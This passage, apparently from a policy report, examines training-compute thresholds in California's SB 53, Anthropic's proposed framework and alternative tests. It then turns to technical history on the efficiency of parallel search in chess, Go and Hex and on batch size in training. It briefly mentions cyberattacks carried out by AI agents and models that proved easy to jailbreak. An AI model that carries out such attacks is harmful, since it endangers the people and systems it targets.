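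The public evidence doesn't establish that compute was the reason. OpenAI has not published the training compute totals of the models involved, and Anthropic says it has no access to other developers' figures, so McCandlish would not have known them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, and added a $100 million cost test, so a model too small for SB 53 would have been too small for SB 1047 as well. SB 1047 did define an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Wiener's complaint therefore makes more sense if the obstacle was the definition of an incident rather than the compute threshold.

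Governor Newsom responded to the summer's attacks with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed in September, and a panel of experts whose recommendations came out on 18 November. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, traced the panel to the cyberattacks by AI agents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting would fix a definition of harm that was too narrow, while a threshold that left some models out would call for the universal standards. The summary doesn't mention training compute, so it is unclear from the proposals which problem the state thought it had.

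*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover. It separately says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Even if compute wasn't the reason this time, California's legislators had made such a gap possible. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, they responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. In the act's opening findings (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risk and need another law. It did not foresee that one of the biggest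 companies would release frontier models below the threshold within about a year.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at the governor's request, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to keep a way of updating or replacing them. California kept the annual review by its Department of Technology, but the department can only recommend a new number, which the legislature has to pass. This process is slow for a field where the number of operations needed to train a capable model can change severalfold in a year.

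### Missed models and false alarms

A threshold can go wrong by catching a weak model or by missing a strong one, though sceptics tend to present both as one failure. Much of Hooker's evidence concerns weak models that are caught. President Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it about sixfold without appearing any riskier than earlier models. Hooker adds that models serving many languages need extra compute for each language, so a single threshold may penalise them for being useful to more people. Defenders consider such false alarms a minor error in a two-stage system.

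The biological threshold also produced the opposite error, because a developer could keep biological data below half of the training material and face only the much higher general threshold. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model, had biological abilities but was not trained mainly on biological data, so it would probably have escaped the lower threshold. The fault lies in the order's definition of a biological model, and a better definition could fix it without abandoning the count.

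McCandlish's disclosure is the clearest evidence that the count misses capable models, which is the more worrying kind of error. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, so the immediate loss is small. The gap would matter more if a developer with equally good algorithms did not want to publish anything.

Parallel waste inflates the count, so it reduces the risk that most worries sceptics, that a capable model will fall below the threshold. Missed models come from developers who get more than usual out of each operation, through better algorithms or less waste. Anthropic credits its low totals mostly to algorithms, but McCandlish does not separate the two effects in the statement. Either way, the result is awkward for regulators, because the developers most likely to have a strong model under the threshold are those best at training.

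Whether a fixed threshold covers too many models or too few also depends on which models lawmakers want to regulate. If they want to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers, the threshold will miss more of them every year as algorithms improve, and the models above it will get stronger. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models, as the EU's test of "high impact capabilities" suggests, the threshold will include many ordinary models as training runs grow, but it can still miss an unusually efficient frontier model. A lower threshold would cover that model but would also require testing many more ordinary ones.

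Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can supplement compute thresholds with capability thresholds rather than choose between them. Cohere doesn't rule that out, and says compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit". The remaining disagreement is about how to treat models below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below its threshold, but California's definition has no similar exception, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

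## The view that the count should be lowered, corrected or joined to other tests

California could bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP under its law by lowering the threshold, adding a test unrelated to compute, or counting a company's total compute instead of each model's separately. It could also correct the count for the design of the machine, as American export controls on computers once tried to do. People who favour such changes mostly accept that the present count fails to cover some capable models, but they want to keep it and fix it.

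### A lower number, for large companies only

Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*, that American law should cover developers who develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

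The duties would be heavier than California's. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. Its tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of research.

Anthropic's only stated reason for the number is its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". McCandlish later disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a better reason. But if the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier illustration, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in just over two years. Anthropic expects something like this and says that, over time, it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities.

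David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks wrote the next day that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of complying more easily than their smaller rivals. The leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

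The factor of 100 is fair for the largest models. It is too high for some others, since McCandlish said that certain models below 10^26 had also advanced the frontier. It also sounds larger than its effect, because under the 2022 scaling law, 100 times more compute cuts the reducible error by half.

Sacks's point about small firms would be strong against a threshold of 10^25 on its own. A run of that size costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, or $12.5 million if the same rented chips have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation. Many startups can raise that much, but Anthropic's second condition, on company size, would exempt them. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million could train the largest model it could afford and still have no duties. A company with $1 billion to spend could pay for 80 runs of 10^25 at the higher estimate,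 so almost any company that meets the size condition could afford a run that meets the compute condition. With the size condition in place, lowering the compute threshold would mostly add models from large companies.

Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer, because more companies will pass $500 million each year if AI revenue keeps growing faster than general prices. Some will be software firms that build their products by fine-tuning another company's open model. If the law attributes the original training to these firms, they could be covered even though their own training was tiny. Anthropic's scope provisions do not settle this or explain how to count the operations.

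The answer to Sacks also depends on whether the draft bill contains the size condition. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language that leaves out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. TechSpot's article focuses on the power to block models and does not give the draft's definition of a covered developer. Anthropic would have little reason to drop a condition that makes the bill easier to pass, so the draft probably contains it.

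Anthropic's criteria could also create a gap. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from AI and spends $900 million on research and development, half of it on a single training run. At 40% utilisation and the same rental price, the run would use 3.6 × 10^26 operations. California's law would apply, because its basic duties cover frontier developers of any size, but Anthropic's criteria would leave the company out.

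*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A bill with a lower threshold might therefore have left a company like this one with fewer duties than it has now. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

Safety advocates criticised how the draft would treat models above the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The evaluators would not need a licence, and Stanciuc quotes a lawyer's warning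 that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If that happened, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would subject more models to inspection, but the inspections would be of little value.

### Tests of money, capability and reach

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four types by what they measure: the developer (its number of employees, for instance), the cost of the model (including its compute), the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws), or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). It advises starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect startups can use headcount or revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse should look at test results. By this reasoning, Anthropic's revenue condition works well for sparing startups but poorly for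 finding dangerous models.

The California panel was wary of company-size tests in general. A small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Anthropic's version handles the huge company reasonably well because it counts only AI revenue and spending on AI research, but it does not address small companies that build influential models.

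Lowering the threshold would not have revealed the weakness in DeepSeek's models either, because it was in their safeguards and no measure of compute could have predicted it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the company's latest models fell below California's threshold, although American government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

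Some lawmakers prefer financial thresholds. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would apply to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, largely keeps the states' definitions but adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California already reserves its most extensive duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

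A developer pays for a chip even when it is idle, so a spending test includes the cost of every kind of parallel inefficiency. At $1.80 an hour per chip, $5 million rents enough chips for 2 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and 6 × 10^24 at 60%, the two ends of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Michigan's test could therefore cover an inefficient developer and exempt an efficient one that had performed nearly three times as many operations.

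Test results and user numbers are closer to what regulators care about than the compute count is. The California panel called both promising but saw practical obstacles. Evaluators do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Both measures also come too late for duties that apply during training.

For these reasons the panel concluded that training compute should not be used alone, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model that the compute presumption does not cover, an annex to the Act requires it to consider benchmark results, the size of the training data and the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also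 alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria do not cover.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. If that is the law's main purpose, leaving out a frontier developer because it trains efficiently is a serious mistake, since regulators could learn from its models what less efficient companies will be able to build next. They would learn much less from a developer whose weak models happen to exceed the threshold.

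### Counting compute by use

The Commission's count for each model leaves out much of the computing that improves models, including many research experiments and the parent models used in distillation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have every AI company account for all its chip time and publish how it divides that time among uses.

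They designed the scheme to slow AI development, not to decide which companies a law covers. It would require companies first to disclose how much compute they use to improve AI capabilities, and then to shift some of it to other uses. They roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities at 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and greatly accelerates it. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

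The company would log each job its chips run, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or program that started it. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human staff would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Jobs that do so include training a stronger model, experimenting with new algorithms, generating training data, and running the internal coding agents that help with this work. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with an error estimate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would check the result.

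In their example, a company puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research and development, 19% into serving customers, 4% into checking for misuse and 4% into other research. Another 2% serves customers whose data is later used in training, and 7% is idle. After the reallocation, the capabilities share falls to about 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The disclosure would therefore also record the compute that models use to answer questions, which training thresholds leave out.

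In the fuller version on their website, Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method would not stop a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to around 6%. The most likely problem is how work gets classified. A company could label an experiment as safety research even though it also made the model more capable, or could run the work on someone else's chips. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later move them to a channel that carries real liability, such as financial filings.

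As it stands, the scheme would make a poor legal trigger because a percentage doesn't measure scale. A tiny laboratory might devote 90% of its compute to capabilities. A law would need an absolute amount, such as a number of chip-hours a year. For example, a company with 300,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, that spent 64% of its chip time on capabilities for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 operations on that work, enough for 24 models of 10^26 each. A company-wide total would include this work even if every released model stayed below California's threshold, and it would also count the parent model when a released model was distilled from it.

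But chip-hours measure capacity, so they don't show most idle loss. Larsen and Dean report spare chips, downtime and new equipment that nobody has switched on as "idle". A chip waiting for data in the middle of a training run still counts as fully used. Two companies could report identical chip-hours for capabilities research even if one performed three times as many operations.

### The proposals against California's criteria

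California's Department of Technology must consider early notice, simplicity, outside verification and whether the definitions still fit frontier models in its yearly review of SB 53. Each proposal does well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

| Test | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable from outside? | Fit with the frontier | Parallel inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
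| 10^25 FLOP alone | Yes | Yes | Partly | Catches efficient models, and many ordinary ones | Counts redundant work, ignores idle loss |
| 10^25 FLOP and company size | Usually | Fairly | Partly, with help from accounts | Misses strong models from small companies | The same, but the research-spending condition also reflects idle loss |
| Spending on a model | Usually | Fairly | Partly, from accounts | Shifts as prices fall | Counts both |
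| Measured capability | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Closest, if the tests are good | Ignores both |
| Company compute by use | Yes, from past use | No | Only through auditors | Good for large companies | Counts both |

Supporters of the lower number could put more emphasis on how it would make large training runs easier to classify. An inspector who sees only billing records for the 90-day run described earlier, with a capacity of 2.3 × 10^26 operations, can't tell whether it passed 10^26. The run performs 4.7 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation and 1.4 × 10^26 at 60%. Both figures are well above Anthropic's number, 10^25, so the inspector would not need to know the utilisation to apply it. The same uncertainty would instead affect smaller models, where a mistake probably matters less.

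Verification deserves more weight than it usually gets. The California panel pointed to an earlier New York City law on automated hiring tools, under which employers decided for themselves whether they were covered and very few reported anything. Revenue is the easiest of these measures to check because accountants already audit it, but it is also the least connected to what a model can do.

The tests differ most in how they treat a developer that becomes more efficient. Suppose it raises utilisation from 40% to 60% and trains the same model. The count of operations does not change, but spending on chips and reported chip-hours both fall by a third. If it instead removes redundant work that made up a quarter of its arithmetic, operations, spending and chip-hours all fall by a quarter. The model is as capable as before in both cases, but only a capability test would give an unchanged result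 each time.

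## How much strength game-playing programs gain from more processors

A programmer can easily measure how much of a chess program's parallel computation was redundant by running the same search on one processor and then on 64, and comparing how many positions each version examined. The programmer can also play the two versions against each other. Programmers have made such comparisons for more than forty years. Extra processors nearly always make the program stronger, but rarely in proportion to their number.

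### Why alpha-beta search resists parallel work

A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and scores each position where it stops. It assumes that each player will choose their best move. Alpha-beta search finds the same best move as searching the whole tree, but skips branches that cannot change the answer.

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the replies to A at 3, 5 and 7 from White's point of view. Black would choose the 3, so A is worth 3 to White. The first reply to B scores 1, which means Black can hold White to 1 or less. B is therefore worse than A, so the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply to C scores 2, the program skips the other replies to C as well, having scored five positions instead of nine.

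If each move is given to a separate processor, the processors working on B and C cannot use A's value of 3 to skip any replies. By the time the first processor has scored all three replies to A, they have scored all of their own. The search takes as long as three evaluations instead of five, so the speedup is 1.67 and the efficiency is 56%. No processor is ever idle, so all of the loss comes from redundant work, which raises the number of operations by 80%.

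In a bigger tree there is much more to lose. With W moves in each position and a depth of D moves, the full tree has W^D end positions. Marsland and Campbell (1982), in *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees*, give the smallest number that alpha-beta must score as

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For 24 moves and a depth of 4, the full tree has 331,776 end positions and the minimum is 1,151. To reach the minimum, the program has to try the best move first in every position. When Marsland and Campbell simulated trees in which the first move was best 70% of the time, which they considered realistic for chess, the average was 2,946. A parallel program that lost all the benefit of skipping would do more than 100 times as much work as that.

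Real programs don't lose all of it, because processors can share what they find. But Kuszmaul (1994), in *Synchronized MIMD Computing*, cites a proof by Raphael Finkel and John Fishburn that a parallel program ignoring the order of the search speeds up only by the square root of the number of processors, or 16 times on 256 processors. If all 256 are busy throughout, they do 16 times as much work as one processor would.

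### From four processors to 512

In 1978 Gérard Baudet tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the possible scores instead of the moves. *Multi-Processor Game-Tree Search* (Marsland, Olafsson and Schaeffer, 1984) illustrates the method with four processors that search the same tree, each for a score in a different range, such as −999 to −500. A narrow range lets a processor skip more branches, and one of the four is certain to find the true score. But even with the narrowest range, every processor must search a minimum tree. Baudet concluded that the speedup could never exceed 5 or 6, however many processors were used. At a speedup of 5, 100 processors would be 5% efficient.

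Later programs waited before dividing the moves among processors. In the method that Marsland and colleagues tested, all the processors first work along the line of play that looked best in a shallower search. They then divide up the alternatives, so each processor starts with a good score to beat. This gave a speedup of 3.35 on four processors.

Marsland and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to communication, to waiting for other processors to finish, and to "search overhead", the extra positions that the parallel version examines. Programmers can often reduce idle time by accepting more redundant work, or the reverse. If all the processors share a table of positions they have already scored, they repeat less work but spend more time sending messages. Experiments that Marsland and colleagues cite suggest that the program ran faster when each processor kept its own table, even though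 it searched more positions.

Before the late 1980s nobody had tried more than about 15 processors on chess. The first attempt with hundreds ran on an nCUBE, a machine built from many small processors. *Speedup Measurements* (Robinson, 1995) reports a speedup of 101 on 256 processors at tournament speed, and an estimated 170 on 512. Efficiency fell from 39% to 33%, so doubling the number of processors made the program about 68% faster. Speedups were much smaller for shorter searches, because a small tree has less work to share out. The programmers also found that it was sometimes better to leave processors idle briefly and then use them at a more useful point in the tree.

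Kuszmaul's program StarTech, written at MIT for a machine called the CM-5, used a similar rule at every position. It searched the first move fully, then used all available processors to test whether any other move was better, and searched those that passed the test one at a time. Kuszmaul found that the running time in seconds closely followed

T = 1.02 × W / P + 1.5 × C + 4.3

The critical path of a search is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. A search with 20,000 processor-seconds of work and a critical path of 10 seconds takes 99 seconds on 256 processors, 59 on 512 and 39 on 1,024. As in Amdahl's law, the part that can't be divided among processors takes up a larger share of the time as processors are added.

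In this formula, the critical path causes only idle loss, since the total work stays the same as processors are added. Redundant work is counted in W, which can therefore exceed the work of a good serial program. The amount of redundant work depended on the method and on how well the program guessed which move to try first. Kuszmaul notes that Zugzwang, a German program with a very similar search, examined only a few percent more positions in parallel than serially, probably because its programmers had worked hard on move ordering. If StarTech always tried the worst move first, its method would be slower than a serial search even with unlimited processors.

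### Positions per second, time to depth and playing strength

Reports of a program's speedup can refer to three different measurements. The first is the number of positions searched per second, which shows how busy the processors are. The second is time to depth, which is how long the program takes to look a fixed number of moves ahead. The third is playing strength, which is what the program's owner wants. Programmers measure it on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% and a 200-point lead means 76%.

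Comparing the increase in positions searched per second with the increase in speed to a given depth shows how much redundant work a program does. On eight threads (streams of instructions that normally run on separate processor cores), one amateur's chess engine searched 6.5 times as many positions per second as on one thread but reached a given depth only 4.06 times faster, so it examined 60% more positions to get there. Crafty, a much older engine, searched 16.3 times as many positions per second on 20 cores and reached its depths 15.3 times faster, so it examined only about 7% more. Both engines used versions of the same method, which searches a position's first move before its alternatives. The two programmers used different test positions, but the difference between the results is large enough that the quality of the programming probably explains much of it.

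Time to depth is no longer a useful measure for many engines. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, switched its parallel method to Lazy SMP in 2016. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Lazy SMP* explains that every thread searches the same starting position, but the threads use different depths or try the moves in a different order. They help each other mainly through a shared table of results. Together the threads examine more of the tree at each depth, so each depth takes longer to complete, but the move chosen is better. In *Time to depth concerns*, a TalkChess forum discussion, a tester who had timed Stockfish on 24 cores was alarmed by the poor results, and others replied that this was normal for Lazy SMP. Stockfish's time to depth had got worse, but its playing strength scaled well.

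The Stockfish project measures strength instead. *Useful data*, a page on the project's wiki, reports matches between a version with one thread and a version with many. The testers adjusted the number of positions each could search until the two were equally strong. With 64 threads, the program had to search about twice as many positions as with one, so half of its search was redundant. The redundant share shrank as the games got longer. The testers predict an efficiency of 80% or more on over 300 threads in long tournament games, but this extrapolates well beyond their data, and they call it a leap of faith.

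Some published efficiencies are too high because they divide one Elo gain by another. In games with 60 seconds per player, Stockfish was 179 points stronger on eight threads than on one. A single thread given eight times as long was 218 points stronger, and the wiki divides the two gains to get an efficiency of 82%. But Elo rises roughly with the logarithm of search time. Eight times as long is three doublings, each adding about 73 points, so a gain of 179 points is equivalent to about 2.5 doublings, or a speedup of 5.5. On eight threads, that is an efficiency of 69%.

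That agrees with what programmers expected. In *SMP SF Formula*, another forum discussion, a developer of the engine Komodo says that a speedup of 5 on eight threads used to be normal and that 6 would be very good. In *Stockfish 8*, testers of the 2016 version compared extra threads with extra time and measured speedups of 1.91 on two threads and 3.52 on four. One of them predicted 6.1 on eight, 9.55 on 16 and 13.4 on 32, so efficiency would fall from 76% on eight threads to 42% on 32.

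### Each doubling buys less

Even when parallel search is perfectly efficient, each further increase in search adds less strength. Using eight threads added 327 points to Stockfish's strength in games of 10 seconds per player, but only 179 in games of 60 seconds. Increasing the program's search depth from 7 to 8 moves added about 190 points, while increasing it from 17 to 18 added 52.

A single thread given eight times as long also gained less per doubling in the slower games, about 73 Elo points compared with 131 in the fast ones, so parallelism does not cause the decline. The discussion *Elo gain by core doubling*, which compares Komodo 14 with Stockfish 11, recommends measuring positions per second alongside Elo, because a small gain could mean either that the extra processors are not speeding up the search or that the extra positions no longer help.

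In chess, part of the decline comes from draws. Two very strong players draw most of their games, so the better one has few chances to win. A tester in *Doubling of time control* fitted a curve to Komodo's results and found that the gain from another doubling of thinking time would reach zero at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, where every game against itself would be a draw. With more time, the program might still find better moves, but its results would not improve.

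### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search never worked well for Go, which has more possible moves than chess and positions that are much harder to score. In 2006 programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move from the results of simulated games. Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik (2008), in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out:

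1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves that look most promising so far, with some allowance for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree, it adds it.
3. It plays a quick simulated game from there to the end.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

The program finally plays the move it has visited most often. This search is also naturally sequential because each choice in step 1 depends on the results of earlier simulated games, as *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) explains.

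Chaslot and colleagues compared three ways to divide the work. In leaf parallelisation, one thread chooses a position and all the threads play simulated games from it. In root parallelisation, each thread builds its own tree, and the program adds up their results at the end. In tree parallelisation, all the threads share a tree and explore it at the same time. Threads using the same results tend to choose the same position, so the program can record a temporary defeat, called a "virtual loss", at each position a thread enters. This steers the other threads elsewhere unless the position is clearly the best.

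They tested the methods in their Go program Mango, on a 13 × 13 board with one second per move. For each method they measured the factor by which it increased the number of simulated games per second, and its "strength speedup", which is how many times as long a single thread would need to play equally well. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of simulated games the parallel program played for each one a single thread would have needed.

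| Method on 16 threads | Speedup in games per second | Strength speedup | Games played per game needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 7.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Root | 16 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| Tree, without virtual loss | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Tree, with virtual loss | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Leaf parallelisation left threads idle while they waited for the longest of the 16 games to finish, and the games were largely redundant. If the first eight from a position are all defeats, the other eight will probably add little. Virtual loss hardly changed how busy the processors were, but it more than doubled the strength speedup of the shared tree.

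The best method varies with the setting. Root and tree parallelisation did about equally well on a 9 × 9 board with four threads. *An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* found that virtual loss worsened performance on a high-energy physics problem when threads shared a tree without locking it. *Parallel Monte-Carlo tree search in distributed environments* found that, on groups of separate computers, combining root and leaf parallelisation scaled well in strength, but several ways of spreading a single tree across the machines did not.

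### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

AlphaGo, the Go program with which DeepMind beat the European champion in 2015, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. The networks suggested moves and estimated who was winning. It used tree parallelisation with virtual loss. DeepMind ran a tournament between copies of the program on different hardware, with two seconds per move:

| Graphics chips | Ordinary processors | Elo | Elo gained per doubling of graphics chips |
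|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

On a single machine, the strength gained from each doubling of graphics chips falls quickly. With one chip, the program lacked the capacity to run its networks, and a second chip removed most of that bottleneck. Doubling from four chips to eight added only 40 points.

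Moving from one machine to a network took eight times as many graphics chips and gained only 47 points. One likely reason is that this networked version searched the tree with 12 threads, compared with 40 on the single machine. The larger networked versions had 24, 40 and 64 threads, so the big gain between 64 and 112 chips probably came partly from the extra threads. After that the returns fell again. The largest version had 35 times as many graphics chips as the single machine with eight, and won 81% of its games against it. It won 53% against the version with 176 chips, which is too close to half to be sure it was better.

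These ratings combine the effects of idle chips, redundant search and diminishing returns. To separate them, DeepMind would have had to measure the single machine's strength with 35 times as long per move.

One comparison isolates the effect of using more of the available hardware. On the same 48 processors and eight graphics chips, AlphaGo had a rating of 2203 with one search thread and 2890 with 40. With a single thread, most of the hardware was presumably idle, waiting for the next position to evaluate.

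### Jones's exchange rate between training and search

Compute thresholds count the compute used in training, while most of these experiments added processors during play. The two are related because a program can make up for less training by searching more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

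Jones used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely from games against itself. It uses tree search to choose better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network on the resulting games. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and played each against the others on its board size. Every training run used a single graphics chip, so the results don't reflect the efficiency lost when training is divided between chips.

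Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, though this may be a coincidence. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column.

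Unlike in chess, the Elo gain in Hex stayed steady until play was nearly perfect, perhaps partly because Hex cannot end in a draw. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

To compare training with search, Jones took networks trained with a search of 64 positions per move and had them play with searches of 1 to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the program was searching only one position per move. A program trained with less compute could therefore catch up by searching more.

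For anyone who plays only a few games, extra search takes much less compute than extra training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of Jones's data, estimates that searching one position with one of the smaller networks takes about 4.1 million FLOP. Choosing a move by searching 512 positions therefore takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP. Jones's largest training runs used 10^17 FLOP, enough for nearly 50 million such moves. Jones explains that search during play has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

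The exchange rate between search and training assumes that the extra search is as useful as the original search. If a program spread its search over many processors and half of the work was redundant, it would need 30 times as many operations instead of 15 to replace the same training. The rate also comes from a single small game, so applying the number 15 to a language model would be a mistake.

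### How far redundant search inflates a count

A count of training compute excludes the search a program does during play, but it can include search that produces training data. Under the European Commission's rule on synthetic data, the compute an AlphaZero-style program uses to play against itself would presumably count if the developer kept the games private.

Redundant search could inflate such a count by very different amounts. Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations, almost all of them to generate games by tree search, with the same losses as Mango on 16 threads. About 9.3 × 10^25 of those operations would have been needed with virtual loss, compared with 3.2 × 10^25 with leaf parallelisation. Both cases use the same number of processors, so a regulator could not correct the count from the size of the machine and would have to know how the program divided its work.

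The worst of these figures probably overstate the waste in a large training run, because the cost of compute discourages it. A developer can also play thousands of separate games at once, each with its own ordinary search, so that no single search has to be divided. The nCUBE and Stockfish results both show parallel search becoming more efficient as the job gets larger. Pressure to save time, however, encourages waste, as it did when chess programmers accepted searching extra positions to avoid waiting for messages.

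Redundancy also depends on what the parallel program is compared with. When Mango ran four separate searches of one second each, it played as well as it did with a single search of 6.5 seconds. Chaslot and colleagues think that the single search tended to get stuck on a mediocre move and that four independent searches were less likely to do so. By the usual definition, the parallel version did less work than needed, which means that the serial program was not the best one available.

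## How batch size limits parallel training

Developers usually spread a language model's training over more chips by enlarging the batch, the set of examples the model processes between parameter updates. Beyond a certain batch size, the extra examples are largely redundant. Researchers have measured this redundancy by training the same small model to the same loss with different batch sizes, and the results are regular enough to fit a formula.

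### Why a bigger batch keeps more chips busy

Training is a long series of small corrections to a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token at each point in some text, and the training program calculates the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes. The program then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next correction starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until this one finishes.

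Within a single correction, the examples do not depend on each other. If a batch contains 1,000 texts, 1,000 chips can each calculate the gradient for one text at the same time, then average the results. Researchers call this data parallelism. To use 2,000 chips in this way, the developer needs a batch of at least 2,000 texts.

The ideal gradient is the average over all the text the model is meant to learn from. A batch gives only an estimate of it, and the error in that estimate is called gradient noise. Like sampling error in an opinion poll, the typical error halves when the number of examples quadruples. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, and one update from 20 examples achieves nearly as much as two updates from 10 examples each. With a very large batch, the estimate is close to the ideal, so doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely improves the update.

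### The price of finishing sooner

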